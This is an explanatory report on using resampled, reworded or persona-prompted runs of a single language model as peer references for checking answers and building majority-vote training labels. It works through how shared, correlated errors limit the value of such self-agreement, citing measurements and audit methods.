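# Can one language model, prompted in different ways, check itself? Sampling, prompts and personas as peer references

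## What a peer reference is, and why one model is asked to supply several

A peer reference is an answer used in place of the correct one when the correct one isn't available. A developer puts the same question to a language model and to some other source, compares the two answers, and counts agreement in the model's favour. The other source might be a person, a second model, or the first model run again with a different random seed, a reworded question or an instruction to play a role. Developers use these comparisons to check answers a model has already given, and to train the model by rewarding it when its answer matches the reference. Running the same model again is the cheapest way to get a reference, but the reference's usefulness depends on how often the model makes the same mistake both times.

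### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model takes the text so far (the context), runs it through its weights, which are the numbers that training has set, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

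Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the model that makes the odds steeper or flatter. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
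| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then picks a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose share of that interval contains it. At temperature 1, "look up the order" covers 0 to 0.637, so it comes up about 64 times in 100. The software adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the computation. The seed is the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence, and reusing it with the same context, settings and numerical conditions reproduces the same text. Always taking the most probable token would remove chance, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that this makes for boring, repetitive text, so most models sample.

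A variant is the model run under one prompt, persona or sampling setting. Each complete answer from a variant is a draw, and a variant can supply any number of draws.

A new seed can pick a different next token from the same probabilities. Once one token differs, the context for later tokens differs too, so the rest of the answer can change a lot. A new temperature changes the probabilities computed from the model's scores, but not the scores. A new prompt changes the scores themselves, because the context is different from the start. The mildest such change is a paraphrase, which asks the same question in different words.

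A persona is also just text in the context, describing a person or role for the model to adopt. It usually sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether solutions were correct, the "Lenient" persona was an instruction to "give partial credit" and not to penalize minor errors. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) pooled votes from many personas, some expert and some lay. None of these changes alters the model's weights, so every variant keeps whatever the model learned in training, true or false.

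Not every user can change every setting. Anthropic's *Release notes* for October 2026 warn that setting the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists Kimi K2.6's temperature as fixed, and its number of answers per request as fixed at one. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference lists the seed setting as deprecated and says that newer models reject requests that specify a number of answers. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines can still change all these settings. Customers of these hosted models can send the same request again, but the other things they can vary are mostly prompts and personas.

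### What stands in for a missing label

The most reliable way to train a model to reason is to let it attempt problems with known answers and reward the correct attempts. Somebody has to supply those answers, which are called labels. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, describe relying on human annotation as costly and hard to scale. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, add a worse problem, which is that labels grow scarcer as models approach or pass the level that people can reliably evaluate. Marking a school arithmetic answer takes seconds, but a specialist might need days to decide whether a forty-page legal analysis has missed the one case that matters, and a second specialist might disagree. Paying for more annotators does not fix this, and an outside check would be most useful on questions like these.

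The usual substitute is a vote among the model's own answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced sampling many lines of reasoning from one model and keeping the most common final answer. *TTRL* (2025) turned voting, until then only a way to get better answers, into a way to train. The training program treats the most common answer, called the majority label, as if it were correct. It then applies the simplest agreement reward, giving each sampled answer 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

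Here is an invented example. A shop raises a price by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%, and the item now costs \$96. What did it cost at first? Five variants of one model answer:

| Variant | Answer |
|---|---|
| Question as written, temperature 1 | \$100 |
| Question as written, temperature 1.5 | \$96 |
| Question reworded as a story about a shopper | \$100 |
| Question plus an instruction to check the result by working forward | \$100 |
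| Question put to "a busy shop assistant" | \$96 |

The majority label is \$100, which is right (100 rises to 120, and a fifth off 120 leaves 96). Three draws earn a reward and two do not. But \$96 is an easy mistake to make, because the two changes seem to cancel. If one more variant had answered \$96, that would have been the majority label, and the same procedure would have rewarded the mistake without any sign of an error.

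The reference can come from a different pool of samples than the answer being tested. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer both a question and a paraphrase of it, and builds the training target from agreement across the two; another form of the method takes the target from a teacher copy of the model, which changes more slowly than the model in training. Self-Harmony, a related method that *Learning What to Practice* (2026) surveys, scores each candidate answer by the harmonic mean of its frequencies under the original and the reworded question. This average is low when support is lopsided. An answer with 80% of the votes under one wording and 10% under the other scores about 18%, while an answer with 45% under both scores 45%. Yang and colleagues instead take the target from the vote of a separate model with its own weights.

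### What variants save, and what they do not

Using a separate model takes more resources. Yang and colleagues say their own method needs twice the parameters and twice the training computation of a method that uses one model. A practitioner also has to find a second model, get permission to use it and keep it running, and a laboratory training its strongest system may have no other model of similar ability. Variants of one model avoid these problems. They are also easy to produce in large numbers, since five wordings combined with twenty personas make a hundred variants, and each can be sampled any number of times.

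In training, some of the references require no extra sampling. Most of these methods use group relative policy optimization, which already samples a batch of answers to every question to compare them with one another. Yang and colleagues sampled twelve per question for their language models. Taking a vote among these existing answers adds almost no computation.

Beyond that batch, every draw costs computation, because the model has to write out its reasoning each time. Ye and colleagues call the cost of sampling more answers prohibitive when the reasoning is long. Their workaround shows how much people will do to avoid it: they show the model pairs of solutions it has already written and ask only for a short final answer, so that the number of extra votes grows with the square of the number of solutions. (All of these votes still come from the one model.)

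Commercial prices show the same split between reading and writing. Claude Opus 5.5 costs \$4 per million tokens read and \$20 per million tokens written, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. With a case file of 10,000 tokens and five answers of 2,000 tokens each, five separate requests cost 20 cents for reading and 20 cents for writing. Caching lets the service reuse its work on an identical opening stretch of text. It cuts the reading to about 6 cents, with 5 cents to store the file on the first request and under a cent for the four later reads, but the writing still costs 20 cents. Batch processing halves the ordinary rates for both, but five answers still cost five times as much to write as one.

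The saving on reading is also easier to lose with personas than with repeated draws, because the cache works only up to the first difference between two requests. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, the system prompt comes before the messages, so putting five personas in five system prompts means paying full price five times to read a case file that follows them. Putting the persona after the file keeps the saving. A second model cannot share it, since each model has its own cache.

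Using variants of one model removes the need for a second model and some of the computation spent reading the input. The model must still generate every answer, so drawing a hundred samples is worthwhile only if they provide more information than a few answers from another source.

### The argument for variants

Practitioners rarely set out the case for variants in full. It needs three premises:

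1. Agreement with a source whose errors are independent is evidence of being right.
2. Changing the seed, the prompt or the persona makes one model's errors independent enough.
3. A reference good enough for voting is good enough to train against.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Suppose two sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 36 cases out of 52, or 69%. If the question has ten equally likely wrong answers instead of one, two mistaken sources seldom choose the same one, and agreement is right about 96% of the time. Now suppose the second source copies the first. They always agree but are still right only 60% of the time, because the value of agreement came entirely from their independence.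 Yang and colleagues connect this to co-training, a 1998 idea in which models trained on two views of the same data help train each other, and to later work showing that views that are too similar mostly agree on the same mistakes. The part on what "independent errors" means examines premise 1, including which kind of independence it needs.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that many sound lines of reasoning lead to the one correct answer, while faulty ones are likely to be diverse and to produce random errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws the optimistic conclusion that if a model reasons correctly more than half the time, a majority vote over enough independent samples approaches 100% accuracy. Even if the model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can win the vote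 if the wrong answers scatter. In the shop example they do not scatter, because one wrong answer is much more tempting than the rest, so two runs can make the same mistake without any contact with each other.

Changing the wording is supposed to help with this. *DE-Venus* (2026) uses agreement between the answers to a question and to its rewrite as an additional constraint on which answers to reward, because the two pose the same problem in different words. Yang and colleagues likewise expect rephrasing to reduce a shared reliance on particular words or structures. But they object that consistency across paraphrases still comes from a single model's predictions, and they use rephrasing to supplement separately trained models. Both positions can be right if rewording removes some shared mistakes and leaves others, so the dispute is about how many it leaves. Three parts of this report cover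 measurements that test premise 2, one for each way of making variants: repeated sampling and temperature; wording, examples and method; and personas. The part on accurate crowds of models then covers whether a crowd's accuracy is good evidence for premise 2, as people often assume.

Premise 3 is easy to miss because voting and training use the same majority label. In a vote, a wrong majority produces one wrong answer and leaves the model unchanged. Training changes the weights, which then produce the next round of references. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points out that, for any one prompt, more voting converges on the model's most common answer, which need not be correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) notes that majority voting at this step assumes the most frequent answer is a reliable label. But a training update combines signals from many questions, so a wrong label on one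 question might do little harm if the others move the weights in the right direction. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reliability of such labels as still poorly understood. The part on agreement as a training reward tests premise 3, including the case in which the references share the errors of the model they supervise.

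## What "independent errors" means and how to measure it

Premise 1 was that agreement with a source whose errors are independent is evidence of being right. In §265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes agreement that is not evidence. Someone checks a memory of a train timetable by calling up a mental image of the same timetable. Wittgenstein compares this to a man who buys extra copies of one day's newspaper "to assure himself that what it said was true" (as quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Private language argument*). The passage also contains the remark that "justification consists in appealing to something independent" (as quoted in Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*).

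The copies do have independent printing errors, though. The press may smudge a figure on one copy and not on the next, so a second copy can settle whether the figure is a 3 or an 8. But if the reporter got the figure wrong, every copy repeats the mistake.

Draws from a language model resemble the copies. For a given question and model, separate runs use separate random numbers and share no text, so one draw carries no further information about another. This is independence given the item, and separate sampling provides it by construction. A peer reference needs independence given the truth: for a given correct answer, an error by one source must not make an error by the other more likely. The earlier calculation with two sources that are each right 60% of the time relied on this when it multiplied 40% by 40% to find how often both are wrong. (Only the errors need to be independent. The answers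 of two good sources should match often, because both follow the truth.)

*Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independent opinion, two of which are enough here. Which notion applies depends on what the opinion-holders have in common.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions. On 80% of the questions, each draw is right with probability 0.95. The other 20% mislead the model, and on those each draw is right with probability 0.10. Misleading questions are equally common whether the correct answer is yes or no. The model's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78%.

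Two draws are both right on 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 72.4% of questions, and both wrong on 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.90² = 16.4%. They agree on 88.8% of questions, and when they agree they are right 72.4/88.8 = 82% of the time. Sources with the same accuracy but errors independent given the truth would do much better:

| | Independent given the truth | Draws from this model |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources both wrong | 4.8% | 16.4% |
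| Two agreeing sources are right | 93% | 82% |
| Majority of nine is right | 97% | 80% |
| Nine unanimous sources are right | over 99.99% | 87% |

If one draw is wrong, the probability that the next is also wrong rises from 22% to 75%, because the first error makes it more likely that the question is misleading. The vote is right on almost every ordinary question and wrong on almost every misleading one, and more draws make both outcomes more certain.

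The 97% follows the pattern of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group and approaches 100%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it is a tempting mistake to treat votes as statistically independent just because no vote influences another. For example, jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witness. A model's samples have even more in common, since they come from the same weights as well as the same question.

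Condorcet's theorem needs both independence and competence, and no way of grouping the questions in the example provides both. Draws within the misleading questions are independent but right only 10% of the time, while draws across all questions are right 78% of the time but have correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as a fundamental tension and includes a more modest theorem for voters who are competent more often than not. Under that theorem, as the group grows, majority accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe such crowds as "fallible but better than small groups".

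The limit in the example is also 80%. The example doesn't quite fit the other half of that summary, because its misleading questions are so misleading that accuracy peaks at five draws and then falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### From a correlation to an effective number

The error correlation, ρ, puts the size of the problem into one number. Let $q_j$ be the probability that a draw errs on item $j$, and $\bar q$ its average over items. Then

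$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_j(q_j)}{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the chance of error across items, and the denominator is the total variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome. Statisticians call the ratio an intraclass correlation. In the example, $q_j$ is either 0.05 or 0.90, so the numerator is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.85² = 0.1156, the denominator is 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.1716, and ρ is about 0.67.

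A formula from survey sampling, usually credited to Kish (1965), turns ρ into an effective number of sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| ρ | 9 draws are worth | 100 draws are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

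Numerical answers allow a more detailed accounting. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly, and measured each error on a logarithmic scale. They write the error of draw $k$ on item $j$ as

$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average bias, $c_j$ is the further error that all its draws have in common on that item, and $u_{jk}$ is whatever remains. The first two terms make up the shared error, and the last is the residual error. If $A$ is the variance of $c_j$ over items and $B$ the average variance of $u_{jk}$ within an item, then ρ = A/(A+B), and the average of $N$ draws has an expected squared error of

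$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

Only the last term shrinks with more draws. With no bias, $A$ = 0.9 and $B$ = 0.1, the expected squared error is 1 for one draw and 0.903 for the average of thirty. Medians and trimmed means cannot get below $\mu^2 + A$ either, because adding the same error to every draw moves them by that amount. Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested the two senses of independence separately. The residuals of different draws were almost uncorrelated given the item (and the prompt version used in that run), but the errors of two draws correlated at about 0.9 across items.

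The effective number describes the variance of an average, and people easily read too much into it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. For that, one needs to know how the errors fall across items. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, work out one such case. They assume that every source's error depends on a hidden, normally distributed score, that any two scores have the same correlation $r$, and that each source is right with probability α. Even the best possible rule for combining infinitely many such sources is then wrong with probability

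$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For sources that are right 78% of the time and $r$ = 0.5, this floor is about 14%. (The correlation $r$ is between the hidden scores, so it isn't interchangeable with ρ.)

### What the other measures miss

Researchers who study whether models make the same mistakes use several statistics, and these can give very different impressions of the same data. Here are four of them for two draws in the worked example, next to their values for equally accurate sources with independent errors:

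| Measure | Two draws | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both err | 100% | 100% |
| Chance-corrected agreement between answers | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Overlap of error sets | 59% | 12% |
| Error correlation | 0.67 | 0 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the first measure for multiple-choice questions. It takes the questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often their wrong answers match. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. This measure detects a shared preference for a particular wrong answer, which is what lets a mistake win a vote. But it doesn't measure how often both sources err, and it is useless on yes/no questions because they have only one wrong answer.

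Chance-corrected agreement is the rate at which two sources agree minus the rate expected by chance, rescaled so that 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa is the standard version. In the table, the chance rate is for sources that each answer yes half the time. The measure can be computed without labels, but it therefore gives the same score of 1 to two sources that are always right and two that always make the same mistake.

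Some researchers instead apply the correction to whether each source was right or wrong, which is called error consistency. For two equally accurate sources, it equals ρ. Kim and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish between identical and different wrong answers. They say a measure by Goel and colleagues (2025) fixes this. That measure adjusts for accuracy, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. A hosted model may not provide those probabilities.

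The overlap of error sets is the number of items both sources missed divided by the number at least one missed. It is easy to explain, but it rises with the error rate even when errors are independent, so it can't be compared across tasks of different difficulty. A more useful figure for supervision is the share of the better source's errors that the other source exposes by disagreeing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calculates this share. In the worked example, a second draw exposes about 25% of the first draw's errors, while an independent source of the same accuracy would expose 78%.

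The effective number uses error correlation (ρ) because ρ removes the effect of the average error rate. However, ρ can't reach 1 when one source errs more often than the other, so Gorbett and colleagues also divide it by the highest value that the two error rates allow. Error correlation also ignores which wrong answer each source gave. For questions with more than two options, reporting ρ along with how often the two sources give the same wrong answer when both err covers most of what matters.

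### Whether shared difficulty should count

All of the correlation in the worked example comes from some questions being harder for the model than others. One could object that this is not dependence between draws, because two students will both tend to miss the hard questions on an exam even if neither copies from the other.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this objection matters. They reanalyzed answers from two public leaderboards, one with 72 models and the other with 451, where earlier work had found strongly correlated errors. The earlier baselines accounted for each model's accuracy. Jo and colleagues also accounted for each question's difficulty, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The correlations shrank substantially, and some turned slightly negative. The paper also proves that a flexible enough baseline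 can explain away any pattern of dependence.

The measured correlation also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues estimated question difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors appeared uncorrelated, because the method treated their shared mistakes as a sign that the questions were hard. The correlation appeared when the data included models from other developers.

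For a peer reference, the measure of error correlation should include correlation caused by shared difficulty. The developer does not know which questions are the bad ones, and an agreeing pair is right 82% of the time whatever the reason for the other 18%. Adjusting the example for question type would bring ρ down to 0, but nine draws would still vote correctly only 80% of the time. "Difficulty" also understates the problem, because the model favors the wrong answer on one question in five. If it were only guessing on those questions, with a 50% chance of being right, nine draws would vote correctly 90% of the time overall instead of 80%.

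Adjusting for difficulty is still useful for deciding whether to pay for another source. If everybody gets a question wrong, a second model or a human annotator won't help much. If only this model gets it wrong, either could help a lot. The difficulty estimate has to come from outside the model, because a single model's errors reflect both the question's difficulty and the model's own weaknesses, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) cautions. Human ratings are one option, though an imperfect one. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.35 and 0.54 between human difficulty and the error rates of a group of models on two sets of mathematics problems.

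### More disagreement without more information

If shared errors are the problem, it seems natural to look for variants that disagree more. An exact identity lies behind this idea, the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, state it for $B$ forecasts $p_b$ of a yes/no event, with average $\bar p$ and outcome $y$ (1 if the event happens, 0 if not):

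$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (p_b - y)^2 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (p_b - \bar p)^2$$

The squared error of the ensemble equals the mean squared error of its members minus their disagreement. Suppose three variants give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the event happens. Their mean squared error is 0.22 and their disagreement is 0.06, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.16, which is the squared error of the average forecast, 0.6.

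Disagreement has a minus sign in front of it, so more of it looks like an improvement. It is one only if the members don't get worse at the same time. Go back to the nine draws in the worked example and replace four of them with coin flips. For the three rows about squared error, each vote counts as a forecast of 0 or 1:

| | Nine draws | Five draws, four coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagree | 11% | 39% |
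| Mean error correlation | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Effective number, by the formula | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Mean squared error of members | 0.220 | 0.344 |
| Disagreement | 0.050 | 0.174 |
| Squared error of the ensemble | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Majority is right | 80.0% | 79.4% |

By the usual diversity statistics the panel has improved enormously, and the vote has become slightly worse. The coin flips added as much error as disagreement, and the two cancel. (The formula also isn't strictly valid for the mixed panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it gives a ratio of variances for raw errors only when every source has the same error variance, and a coin flip's is higher than a draw's.)

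A coin flip is easily shown to be useless as a peer reference. Draws that agree with one are right 78% of the time, the same as draws overall. Agreement with another draw raises this to 82%, and agreement with a truly independent source of the same accuracy would raise it to 93%.

A very high temperature or a confusing persona could make some of the answers close to random, which would have much the same effect as adding coin flips to the panel. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore never treat ρ alone as evidence of diversity. They credit a change with reducing the error on items only if it lowers $A$, the variance of the shared error, and makes the team more accurate.

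Sources that are better than coin flips can mislead in the same way. The rate at which two sources err together is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates. Gorbett and colleagues use this to break down how often two models accept the same false claim. Suppose both sources err 10% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.5. They err together on 5.5% of items. Now swap the second source for one whose errors correlate at only 0.2 but which errs 40% of the time. The joint error rate rises to 6.9%.

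Hossain and colleagues found another version of the problem, in which the errors are concentrated in one group of judges. The average correlation across the whole panel can then fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

### An audit on a few hundred items

A developer who wants to use variants as references can test them first on items with trusted labels. The items should come from the same mix of questions that the variants will face in use. A reasonable design takes 300 items and three variants, with three draws from each variant, plus nine draws from the ordinary prompt as a control. That makes 5,400 answers. Four things are worth computing:

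1. The accuracy of each variant, and the error correlation between draws from the same variant and between draws from different variants. If the two correlations are about equal, changing the prompt did nothing that a new seed would not have done.
2. How often an answer is right when a reference agrees with it, compared with how often it is right overall. This is the quantity that a peer reference exists to raise.
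3. The accuracy of a majority vote among the nine variant draws, compared with a vote among the nine control draws and with the best single variant.
4. On questions with several options, how often two wrong answers match.

The control draws matter most because they take about as much compute to generate as the variants. If a vote over personas beats a single answer but only matches a vote over nine control draws, the personas did not contribute to the improvement.

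A second baseline is a simulated panel with independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a template, though for a panel of different models. Kohli estimated how often each judge gave each answer for each correct label, separately for items of low, medium and high difficulty, as measured by the disagreement among 100 human annotators. He then drew every judge's vote at random from those rates, 10,000 times per item, and compared the simulated majority's accuracy with the real majority's. The amount by which the real majority falls short measures the dependence that difficulty doesn't explain.

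Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves the error rates but breaks any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The difficulty bands need to come from something other than the audited model's own errors. In the worked example, bands based on those errors would reproduce the 80% exactly and show no shortfall.

Developers usually estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. They redraw 300 items from the audit set with replacement, keeping all the answers to an item together, recompute every statistic, and repeat this a few thousand times. Treating each vote as a separate observation is a serious error. Hossain and colleagues found that it understated the variance by a factor of about 2.85 with ten judges whose errors correlated at 0.21. In up to 28% of their comparisons, it also produced a significant difference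 between two systems that disappeared when they treated each item as one observation.

Their intervals also show what precision to expect. On 400 labelled pairs, an estimated correlation of 0.20 had a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.25. For three much more accurate judges, an estimate of 0.56 had an interval from 0.42 to 0.68. Accurate models are harder to audit because they leave fewer errors to compare. A model that errs on 5% of 300 items makes only 15 errors. Solving this problem requires more items rather than more draws per item.

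With 300 items, the 82% accuracy of agreeing pairs in the worked example would have a margin of about 5 points, enough to rule out the 93% expected from independent sources. The gain over a single draw, from 78% to 82%, has a smaller margin of about 2 points because both figures come from the same items. A developer who tries dozens of prompts should choose among them using half of the items and report results on the other half, because otherwise some of the apparent independence will be luck.

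Statistical models can estimate error rates without labels from how often repeated answers agree, but the standard ones assume that the answers are independent given the truth. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) tested such a model on repeated judgments in 42 settings, and the model underestimated the total error rate in all of them. The paper's own model lets each item have its own propensity, which helps considerably, but without labels it still has to assume that the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

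Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for items without labels. They ask both sources to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both sources accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it is weak evidence that the sources share no errors.

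Kohli cautions that a bootstrap interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling items, for the judges and dataset tested. A new kind of question or a new model version therefore needs a new audit.

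## Sampling the same prompt again, and at higher temperature

The easiest variant to run is the same model and prompt with a new seed. Its value as a reference depends on how much of the model's error changes between samples rather than recurring in all of them.

### Two and a half million estimates

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this split on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The answers are numbers, so a sampled answer that is too high can offset one that is too low. Averaging is therefore more likely to help here than on multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer can only be outvoted.

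Fifteen open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered 529 questions from a public collection called realFP. The true answers run from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and half lie between about 60 and 40,000,000. The models worked in teams of 2 to 30 copies, at temperature 0.4. All members of a team got the same prompt, and none saw another's answer before giving its own. This produced 2.51 million answers, about 350 per question for most models. A team's estimate was the geometric mean of its members' estimates, which averages them on a logarithmic scale.

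The study measures errors in orders of magnitude. An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. Errors beyond 5 count as 5, so that a few absurd answers don't dominate. The questions were hard for these models. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12–34% of questions, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30–63%.

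Suppose the true answer is one million and five draws have errors of +1.9, +2.0, +2.0, +2.1 and +2.3 orders of magnitude. Their mean is +2.06, so the team's estimate is about 115 million. Without the shared +2, the errors would be −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 and +0.3, their mean would be +0.06, and their median would be 0 instead of +2.0. Neither the mean nor the median reduces the shared error, and adding more draws with the same +2, even up to thirty, wouldn't reduce it either.

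Most of the error in the study was of this kind. The median error correlation across models was ρ = 0.906, which makes thirty draws equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. Teams of thirty reduced error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4% compared with a single answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the team was no better than one copy.

To see how much averaging could have helped, Fortuna and Bertalanič kept the size of every error but gave each one a random sign, so that the errors on each question centred on zero. Simulated teams of thirty cut the error by 74–79%. The real teams achieved about 2% of that reduction. Teams reassembled at random from all the draws on a question did almost exactly as well as the real ones, so hidden dependence between the runs does not explain the gap.

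Two other question sets gave similar results:

| Question set | Questions | Median ρ | Error removed by thirty draws (median) | Removed if draws were unbiased and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| realFP | 529 | 0.906 | 1.7% | 74–79% |
| Science Olympiad | 500 | 0.887 | 1.0% | 57–76% |
| Counting objects in containers | 15 | 0.763 | 2.1% | 81–85% |

The one large exception was gpt-oss-20b, whose error fell by 21.7% on the container questions. Averaging should help most on that set because it has the lowest correlation, but fifteen questions are too few to support a strong conclusion.

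Part of the shared error comes from every model overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones, with the crossover at around two million for the median model. A straight line through this trend explains a median of only 17% of the shared variance, and the rest differs from question to question. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared error. An audit flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the key, and removing them made little difference.

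Correcting the estimates with labelled questions helps a little. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction line on nine tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest, which raised the median gain for a team of thirty from 1.5% to 4.3%. The improvement came from removing the overall bias. The variance of the shared error hardly changed, because a correction that depends only on the estimate adjusts a badly wrong estimate by the same amount as a correct one of the same size.

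I would not carry the 0.906 over to every use of sampling, and the reason is in the set-up.

The models ran with extended reasoning off and a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the prompt asked for the final number before the explanation. Samples produced this way have little opportunity to reach different answers through different lines of reasoning, which are supposed to be the source of variety in sampling.

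### Raising the temperature

Fortuna and Bertalanič also ran four of the models in teams of ten at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The typical interquartile range of a team's answers rose from 0.100 orders of magnitude at the lowest temperature to 0.438 at the highest, which means the middle half of the estimates covered a factor of about 1.3 at 0.4 and about 2.7 at 1.0. Team error changed by about 1% at most. It stayed near 1.9 orders of magnitude, so the centre of a team's answers was still typically wrong by a factor of about 80.

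This may be because raising the temperature in the softmax formula gives unlikely tokens more chances but doesn't change the tokens' ranking by probability or add knowledge that could correct a mistaken belief. This argument applies only to single tokens. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same final answer, so the most common answer could still change with temperature, and only experiments can show how often that matters for a vote.

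In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on four tasks of 100 questions each. They took votes of 9, 15 and 21 samples, either all at one temperature or spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.0. Accuracy was 0.11 to 0.41 percentage points lower with the spread temperatures, depending on the number of samples, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points on any task.

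Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried several temperatures on gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that reasons before it answers. The test was a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and a vote among eight attempts at each:

| Temperature | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 40 |
| 1.0 (mean of 21 runs) | 39.3 |
| 1.2 | 37 |

Repeated runs at temperature 1.0 had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and the other settings had one run each, so these scores don't show whether temperature affected performance.

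Nitarach concludes that sampling at temperature 1.0 already makes the errors nearly independent, citing a negative error correlation on every problem where he could compute it. Those correlations are an artefact of his formula, which compares the attempts on one problem with the success rate on that same problem. When some of the $N$ attempts succeed and others fail, the formula always gives −1/(N−1), which is −0.143 for eight attempts regardless of the model. A useful estimate has to compare error rates across problems, as ρ does.

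### Ten ratings from the same judge

A model might be less consistent at checking someone else's answer than at producing its own. Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. They used 250 responses and three prompts, one of which withheld the reference. Each model rated each response ten times under each prompt at temperature 0.7, for 52,500 ratings in total.

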